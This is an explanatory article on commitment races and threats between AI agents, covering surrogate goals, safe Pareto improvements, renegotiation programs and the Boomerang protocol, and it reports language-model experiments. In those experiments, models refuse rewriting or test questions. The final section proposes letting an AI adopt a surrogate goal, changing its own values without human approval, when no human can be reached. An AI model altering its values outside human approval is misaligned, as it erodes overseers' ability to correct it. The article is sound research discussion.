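If the targets adapt first, threats can persist. Suppose half of the targets refuse at first and 20% of threateners threaten everyone. Refusing costs a target $2,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the refusers start to pay. Once nobody refuses, indiscriminate threateners earn as much as selective ones and have no reason to change. Threats can stay rare in a population that begins with many refusers and few indiscriminate threateners, but they may never become rare in one that begins with the opposite mix.

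The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk says that cooperation among targets could favour an outcome without threats, but that other factors could favour threateners. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, where everyone prefers the same outcome and only needs to be sure that the others will do their part, from bargaining problems, where they want different outcomes. Agents that can read each other's code can solve many collective action problems by promising to cooperate if and only if the others do.

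Each target is tempted to leave refusing to others, which is a collective action problem. A thousand targets could each commit to refuse if at least 700 of them make the same commitment. Alice would then lose money by threatening everyone. Threateners could make a similar agreement, because each gains when the others carry out their threats, which teaches targets to pay. Targets probably have the easier task, because threateners also compete with each other for the targets' money.

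A fair demand has the advantage that more agents will accept it. Suppose two parties choose demands without seeing each other's, and get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Asking for 50 succeeds against everyone who asks for 50 or less. Asking for 60 succeeds only against those who ask for 40 or less, so it does better on average only if agents who ask for 40 or less outnumber those who ask for between 40 and 50 by more than five to one. DiGiovanni expects that aggressive demands won't be the norm for roughly this reason. He also notes that evolution tends to favour agents that care about symmetric ideas of fairness for their own sake.

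A larger demand can be worth making at less one-sided odds. If the other party will ask for either 50 or 10, asking for 90 is better on average than asking for 50 once agents who ask for 10 outnumber those who ask for 50 by more than 1.25 to one. An AI that expects to meet mostly very timid agents might therefore demand nearly everything instead of a modestly unfair share. Treating both sides symmetrically can also fail to single out one fair split. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both symmetric, but their splits of the 100 computers differed by 17.

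### A proposed solution for superintelligence

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) gives a more detailed reason for optimism than the claim that an agent can avoid simulating others until it has committed. It argues that a superintelligence doesn't have to commit in a hurry. The superintelligence only has to commit before it simulates the other side, and before its own deliberations become too long for the other side to simulate. It can therefore choose a commitment that does limited damage if it clashes with someone else's.

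In the author's example, two parties divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The first step leaves both with 49%. Each is then two points short, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, which leaves both further short, and so on. The process ends with 47% each. If each side commits to taking *T*%, the same rules leave each with (200 − 3*T*)%.

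| Each side commits to taking | Each side ends up with | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66% | 2% | 96% |

The further destruction is meant to discourage large demands. Without it, a party facing someone who demands 51% gets 49% whether it asks for 51% or 70%, so it might as well ask for 70% in case the other party demands less. With it, the party gets 47% if it asks for 51% but only 28% if it asks for 70%. The scheme works well when both sides can roughly predict each other's demands. The author expected superintelligent agents to do so because they would understand each other's biases.

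On 13 April 2025 the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%. One worry was that a party might accidentally imagine the other accurately while still deciding what to commit to. Three days later the author described a more serious flaw. Suppose an agent plans never to yield to an immovable opponent unless the opponent became immovable before it could have known about this exception. An opponent can then win by becoming immovable without having thought about how others will respond, which rewards the haste that causes commitment races. The exception seems harmless because it prevents some disastrous clashes and, since it doesn't apply to anyone who knew about it, can't encourage anyone to become immovable.

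A commenter argued that refusing an immovable opponent can still punish the earlier decision to become immovable, even when the agent that made it has since changed. If many agents hid how they had become immovable, others would suspect every immovable opponent, and hiding it would stop working. The author thought this might be right, but found it hard to see how refusal could influence agents too simple to predict it. Perhaps a complex agent's decisions are built from simpler steps that a simple agent can imagine. The author now claims only that the scheme stops a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster.

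### Will capable agents converge on one policy?

If all capable agents ended up with the same bargaining policy, and each knew this, they could avoid clashes without communicating. Soto argues that we can't assume this will happen just because superintelligent agents should be able to solve problems that people can't. He thinks that reasoning works well for problems whose difficulty is fixed, such as beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share, and he sees no general reason why cooperation should improve faster.

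DiGiovanni gives several more reasons to doubt that agents will converge. They may have to make important commitments while they are still far less capable than they will become. Two agents that accept the same decision theory can still model a situation differently, or pay attention to different evidence about each other. The best way to bargain also depends on the opponent, so an AI that mostly faced stubborn opponents early on may learn to give way, while one that mostly faced timid opponents may learn to insist.

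Competition might also favour agents that do what an updateless agent would do. DiGiovanni replies that it favours agents whose visible policies lead others to treat them better. That advantage doesn't extend to a fair demand that others see only after making their own. If an agent's prior leads it to expect more from a larger demand in such a case, he doubts that competition will teach it otherwise.

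An AI's training can also change which decision theory it favours. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained a language model, Kimi K2.6, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against its twin. Cooperating makes sense if the model treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do. The training rewarded attempts that defected more than attempts that cooperated, which strengthened the reasoning behind defection. Even in its answers to abstract questions, Kimi became more sympathetic to causal decision theory, which recommends defecting because one's choice doesn't cause the twin's.

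Today's language models also differ in how they behave in games. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational, and also differed in how forgiving they were and how they dealt with exploitation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models on games that include Chicken, a version of Chicken with a heavier penalty for crashing, and a game of dividing 100 tokens in which both players get nothing if their demands are incompatible. As the title indicates, the models grew more alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate.

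Greater capability doesn't seem to have solved even the easier collective action problems. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. They also cite earlier work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. These models generally couldn't make binding conditional promises, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do if they could read each other's code.

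Agents that differ could still avoid clashes if they predicted each other well. In the study of seven models, the researchers calibrated a method on only 5 to 10 scenarios, and it then accounted for about half of the variation in a model's later decisions, and up to 70% in the best case. An opponent could learn a good deal this way about whether a model tends to yield, but far from the near-certainty a driver needs before going straight.

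Prediction matters even more when agents can't communicate or otherwise affect each other, the setting Chan (2025) studies in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*. Some models are inclined to cooperate because they expect similar agents to reason as they do, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. But Chan warns that such a model can lose out to different models that lack this inclination, unless it is also good at telling which models share it. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable in this way.

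Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high level of updatelessness and easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. DiGiovanni is more hopeful, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. A reader asked him why people shouldn't then leave the problem to the AIs, which will understand it better. He answered that early AIs might be good at most things and still handle commitments badly, and that their developers might build bad commitments into them. For example, he would advise developers against training an AI to follow the Fair Policy without taking other precautions.

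## Reducing the harm when threats are made or commitments clash

None of the policies described so far prevents every threat or clash of commitments. The following proposals are meant to reduce the harm from those that still happen.

### Giving a threatener something harmless to threaten

Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. Leaving would cost the business $400 and earn the rival $400, while the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage. An AI agent decides for the business and gives in to such threats 60% of the time. When it refuses, the rival always carries out the threat.

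The owner now gives the agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that others can threaten harmlessly. The agent must care about the rival burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about the rival spending $100 on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn its own money instead. The agent still gives in 60% of the time, but when it refuses, the rival burns $100 and the business loses nothing.

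| What the rival threatens to do | Rival's average gain | Business's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on advertisements | $200 | $640 |
| Burn $100 | $200 | $240 |

A surrogate goal doesn't change bargaining power, because the rival wins as often as before and loses as much when it fails. The business still loses the market 60% of the time. The surrogate goal only removes the damage from threats that the agent refuses, and doesn't deter threats.

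According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky later independently had a similar idea. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the added goal to a honeypot.

The agent has to care equally about both outcomes. If it gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, each threat would earn the rival $50 on average, so the rival would go back to advertisements. If it gave in to 90%, each threat would earn the rival $350 on average, and people who could not have profited before would start threatening the business.

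If the agent cares exactly equally about both threats, the rival has no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of real harm. If it gave in to threats of advertisements 59% of the time, those threats would earn the rival only $195. But a rival who doesn't notice the surrogate goal would then face a slightly tougher agent, and the business would suffer real harm slightly more often. The owner could instead have the agent treat a threat to burn $95 like a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, which would make the threat to burn money worth $2 more to the rival.

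The rival also has to be able to verify the surrogate goal. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is only pretending and would refuse every threat to burn money, such a threat is worth $170 (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100), less than the $200 from advertisements. To offset this doubt, the agent would have to treat a threat to burn $34 as seriously as $100 of advertisements. An agent whose policy others can read doesn't need to offer this much.

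### When the threatener's costs are hidden

The illustration assumes that the agent knows how much the rival would lose by carrying out each threat. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers a case where only the threatener knows this loss, which includes damage to its reputation and the effects of third parties' reactions.

Suppose the advertisements would also expose one rival to $600 of legal costs, and the agent doesn't know this. The rival would lose $40 on average by threatening to run them, so it would leave the business alone if the agent had no surrogate goal. If the agent has one, the rival can instead threaten to burn money, which carries no legal risk, and that threat is worth $200. The business then loses $240 on average to a rival that otherwise wouldn't have threatened it.

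Another rival might expect the advertisements to bring in $50 of new customers. It would keep threatening to run them, because doing so is worth $220 to it. Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", leaving the threatener no better or worse off, while still drawing threats away from what the target really cares about. When costs are private and vary between threateners, a single exchange rate between burning and advertising can't achieve both aims for every threatener.

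### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it as follows. Let *p* be the list of strategies that the parties would have used, and *f*(*p*) the list after the change. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every party *i* and every possible *p*,

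*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*),

and at least one party does strictly better for at least one *p*.

In one of their examples, two parties that would go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the first party would win 70% of the time, and each party would lose 15 by going to war. Fighting is worth 55 to the first party and 15 to the second, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30.

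The parties don't have to agree on what a fair division would be. The first may think it deserves 90 and the second may think it deserves 50, and both still prefer the lottery to the war. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, by contrast, help only if both parties accept the same one, and capable agents may not converge on one. (The parties do have to agree on who would probably have won, which can be hard when each keeps its strength secret.)

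Keeping demands as they were also avoids two ways an attempt to reduce conflict can backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that raising a party's demands would make clashes more likely, and lowering them would make the party easier to exploit.

### Surrogate goals in language models

An owner may not be able to make an AI agent treat a harmless threat exactly like a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with language models, in what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In one version of this scenario, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in another it threatens to burn as much money as spreading them would cost. Each scenario also has a version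 with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

In early trials, some models tended never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, since an agent that refuses everything treats all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to always give in to highly effective threats and to ignore empty or silly ones. So the experiment shows how well a model can carry over a given pattern of concessions, but not how it would respond without these instructions.

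They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it responds to ordinary threats.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second prompt has the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third asks how to respond to the rewritten version.
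- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations. The one in which the model decides whether to give in contains only an ordinary threat. If it also revealed that the real threat was to burn money, the model might refuse to give in because burning the money wouldn't harm its user.

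The models were GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all at least about two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In the main fine-tuning tests, they trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

The main measure compares how often a model gives in to an ordinary threat before the change with how often it gives in to the matching surrogate threat (a threat to burn money) afterwards. The researchers squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the squares. If a model gave in to every ordinary threat 50% of the time and every surrogate threat 60% of the time, the score would be 0.01. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

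The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses, so chance alone creates differences. Two identical models that give in 50% of the time would get an average score of 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 percentage points. They corrected for this by subtracting the expected effect of chance, so some estimates are slightly below zero.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best. The three-step method came close, and simple prompting did far worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the stronger GPT-4. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced valid results. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither generally made models more likely to give in to pointless threats.

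A surrogate goal shouldn't affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening it. An agent that really hated burnt money might waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was using the burning as a threat.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Typical change when nobody makes a threat |
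|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 points if the model reasons in writing first, over 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Simple prompting also harmed general abilities the most. It made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in knowledge, mathematics and coding. Overall, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

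Newer models would probably follow the simple prompt better, so the ranking may no longer hold. A more lasting limitation is that the experiment has no threatener. In the illustration, the rival loses $5 for each percentage point by which the agent gives in less often to threats of burning than to threats of advertisements. If the gap were 3 points, the rival would stick to advertisements unless the agent gave a threat to burn $65 the same weight as $100 of advertisements. The squared score can't show whether a model gives in less often to burning than to advertisements, or more often.

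The responses were also simpler than in real disputes, because the models could only give in or refuse. A business might instead answer hostile advertisements with a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

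Surrogate goals deal with threats, but two parties can also clash simply because both ask for too much. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants that have to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same slot.

| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
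| **First chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting, and each is a program that can read the other's code. Each side expects the other to submit a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. Each side therefore submits a program that always insists, so neither program uses its ability to read the other's code, and no meeting takes place.

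A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program its owner would have used anyway, which is its default:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    play my default against it
else:
    work out what happens if our defaults play each other
    if we both propose the same improvement on that outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
    else:
        play my part of the original outcome
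```

If both assistants propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, they get 1 each instead of nothing, and neither has to give up its original demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more alarming example, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the talks break down, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device.

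DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each party will be willing to use some renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. No punishment here means that when two programs fail to renegotiate, the other side treats a renegotiation program just as it would have treated that program's default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or if the two propose different improvements, nothing changes. If they propose the same improvement, both parties do at least as well as before. The proof also assumes that a party which expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

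### Which improvement should they choose?

If one assistant proposes slot 1 after a clash and the other proposes slot 2, they have only moved their disagreement to the second stage. Researchers call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both parties.

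Under somewhat stronger assumptions about punishment, every party is willing to accept a minimum equal to its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each assistant. In the game of Chicken used earlier, it is −1, the payoff of a driver who swerves alone. Two drivers whose defaults would lead to a crash could therefore both swerve and each pay a fine of 1, instead of each losing 100.

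Offering this fallback is fairly safe because it gives the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely. If a driver offered more, the other driver would have a reason to leave the first driver's favourite outcome out of its own set. Yudkowsky's step-down relies on a similar idea. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be higher in general, since there are always some beliefs under which the parties get stuck at the minimum.

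How much the guarantee helps depends on the game. If two parties can split 100 any way they like, the worst efficient outcome for either party is to get nothing. The guarantee then doesn't help if a breakdown also leaves both with nothing, but it helps a great deal if a breakdown means a war that leaves each at −50.

The assumptions about punishment may also fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might base its demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against anyone who does. It also says the published method offers its fallback too freely, so a party risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the researchers haven't yet formally confirmed that it works.

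The theory also assumes that both parties choose their programs independently and can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to other programs. Clippy needed the same kind of check to trust Friendly's promise not to demand more. Surrogate goals might make this easier, because the other side could just check that the agent's goals have changed.

### Higher demands once conflict is cheap

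Parties that expect a clash to do little damage may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may be less careful with matches. The earlier game of splitting 100, with demands of 60, can show how much this matters.

Suppose a safe Pareto improvement raises each party's payoff in a clash from 0 to *s*. Each party then commits with probability 10/(50 − *s*) in the symmetric equilibrium.

| What a clash leaves each party | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each party |
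|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 40, but both commit only as often as before | 20% | 4% | 49.6 |

A party would get 40 by conceding, so the third row has the same kind of fallback that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee. If the parties kept their old strategies, this fallback would raise their average from 48 to 49.6. But because it removes their reason to hold back, both always commit and they average only 40. The fallback is still a "safe" improvement in the technical sense, because it makes every clash less harmful and the definition doesn't cover changes in the parties' strategies.

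The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it not expected a clash to do little harm.

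Participation independence ensures that nobody makes their own position worse by taking part. It doesn't rule out the third row of the table, where both parties demand 60 from everyone because they expect to renegotiate. Foreknowledge independence would keep them in the last row. It would also protect an agent that meets others who refuse to renegotiate, because the agent wouldn't have raised its demands in the hope of renegotiating. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't decided whether foreknowledge independence is necessary and finds the argument for it less clear, but the table gives a fairly strong reason to want it.

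### Surrogate goals adopted too late

A similar problem arises if the owner of the business decides how tough its agent will be while planning to give it a surrogate goal later. Refusing threats will then do the owner no harm, so the owner has a strong incentive to make the agent refuse. A rival who realises this has no reason to go along with the surrogate goal, and will threaten to run advertisements as before.

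An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how tough to be has a stake in the outcome, because it really wants to prevent the burning. This is why Oesterheld thinks surrogate goals should come before any other bargaining commitments. He has also warned that an owner who plans to use surrogate goals in twenty years could spoil them by making many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train its AI systems.

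This condition is hard to meet in practice. A company that has heard of surrogate goals could easily take more risks in designing its agents without noticing, and outsiders would struggle to check what it would have done otherwise.

### Better than the default, but is it the best choice?

Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. Proofs about them typically compare an agent that has one with the same agent playing the original game in its default way, so they don't show that a surrogate goal is better than the owner's other options, such as refusing every threat. In the advertising example, the surrogate goal reduces the average loss from $640 to $240, but an agent that visibly refused every threat would lose nothing if the rival responded by leaving it alone.

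One reply is to look for an improvement that works whatever the default strategy is. A renegotiation program comes close, because an owner who prefers to refuse all threats can make refusal the default and still renegotiate if a clash occurs. Another reply is to treat the decisions separately, first adopting the surrogate goal and then choosing the best policy for an agent that has it. That policy might well be to refuse threats, but the surrogate goal would still be useful against rivals who make them anyway, as long as they can be persuaded to threaten to burn money.

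Neither reply rules out a conflict between refusing threats and reducing harm. A target that loses nothing by refusing can refuse more convincingly, so threateners who depend on doing real damage may choose not to threaten the harmless goal.

### Commitments that can still be withdrawn

A protocol called Boomerang tries to prevent clashes by adding a delay before each commitment becomes binding. The name comes from a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver throws out the steering wheel, but it flies back after a fixed time and the driver gets one last chance to catch it.

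Suppose the waiting period is one minute. One driver commits to going straight, and the other does the same a second later, before seeing the first commitment. Under ordinary rules they would crash, but under Boomerang each can still withdraw, and everyone knows who committed first. Only the later driver may make their final decision depend on the other's, so that driver can choose "withdraw if the first driver doesn't" and swerve only if necessary.

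The waiting period could easily start new races, so the protocol has rules to prevent them.

| New race | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| To make a commitment binding sooner | Every commitment has the same waiting period, and nobody can shorten it |
| To show first that one won't withdraw | Each party submits its decision in a scrambled form and reveals it after the deadline. Anyone who learns the decision earlier can cancel the commitment |
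| To submit a decision early as a hint of firmness | Nobody can submit a decision until part of the waiting period has passed |

The drivers can also use the waiting period to find a better deal. In the protocol's main example, winning is worth 10, swerving is worth -20 because the car ends up in the bushes, and a crash is worth -100. The second driver could propose that both stop, and offer to declare the first driver the braver one and pay them 1. The first driver would get 11 instead of 10, and the second would lose 1 instead of 20. An extra rule lets the first driver's decision depend on the second driver keeping this promise. The first driver may reject the offer, hoping for a better one, so the protocol needs a time limit to stop the drivers from haggling until it's too late.

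A party that is willing to withdraw may invite others to demand more, which was also the objection to adding a condition to the 60% demands. Boomerang reduces this danger by letting only the later party decide conditionally. But that party can still go straight regardless and hope that the first driver backs down. With these payoffs, the first driver does better to hold firm as long as the chance that the later driver goes straight regardless is below 30/110, or about 27%. A later driver with a strong enough reputation for ruthlessness could therefore still win.

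The protocol also leaves the race to commit first in place, and may encourage more parties to enter it by making it less dangerous. Its main advantage is that a hasty commitment no longer has to be final.

Everyone would also have to make their commitments through the same system, such as a blockchain or an international body that records when each one arrives. A party that can bind itself more quickly elsewhere has a reason to do so. A party could also announce its decision publicly and assign an agent to submit it. If others know the agent is reliable, they will believe the announcement before the deadline, although they will have no proof that would let them cancel the commitment.

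### Revealing secrets only to those who will not exploit them

Some clashes happen because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second's army is weak or strong, and the second accepts it or fights.

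Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and the second country would win 30% of the time if weak and 70% if strong. It will accept 20 if weak but insist on 60 if strong. If the first country thinks there is only a 20% chance the second is strong, it does best to offer 20, which leads to war if the second is strong. In that war, the second country gets 60 on average and the first gets 20, after subtracting the cost of fighting. If the first country had known the second was strong, it could have offered 65 and kept 35, and both would have done better.

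The strong country could prove its strength by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, which the first country could use for a sneak attack. So the strong country keeps them out, and the two countries go to war even though both would prefer the split.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. The second country commits to let the inspectors in if, and only if, the first has committed to accept the agreed split and not to attack. Otherwise, the first country learns nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such commitments, every efficient outcome can be stable if it gives each party at least as much as it could get when the others try to punish it for breaking the agreement.

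They also show how programs could do this without being identical. Each program simulates the others to see whether they will disclose and cooperate. To prevent the simulations from running forever, each program sometimes discloses and cooperates without checking, and a shared random signal ensures that they all do this at the same time. Someone could exploit the lack of checking, but if it happens with a probability of 1%, they can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

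This method might also help with surrogate goals. The agent could give in to threats to burn money only if the rival proves that its threat of advertisements would have been profitable. The rival facing $600 in legal costs could not prove this, so it would no longer gain from the surrogate goal. An honest rival may not want to show its accounts to the business it is threatening, but it could agree to if the agent had committed to use them only to check the proof.

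A major difficulty is that reading an agent's code may reveal its secrets before it has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy code separate from its private information. Alternatively, the agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both sides have agreed to share. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. Neither human institutions nor AI systems could do this when the paper appeared, and AIs from different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments. Conditional disclosure also doesn't determine which of the many efficient outcomes the parties should choose.

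### Keeping the option open

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni argues that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, though this is far from certain. An AI or its developers might make a crude commitment that rules them out, or might remove other parties' reasons for taking part.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they misunderstand safe Pareto improvements when someone explains them. It has found that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. It also worries that training models to avoid these mistakes could make them delay commitments that would have helped.

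Few people work on these questions. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk put the total at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes limited staff as the bottleneck. A later post listed in the Center's *Research* examines three reasons an agent might still opt out: the temptation to demand more, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and the problem of choosing between improvements.

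Some precautions would require very little from developers. Suppose a developer forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible rule against misalignment, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.
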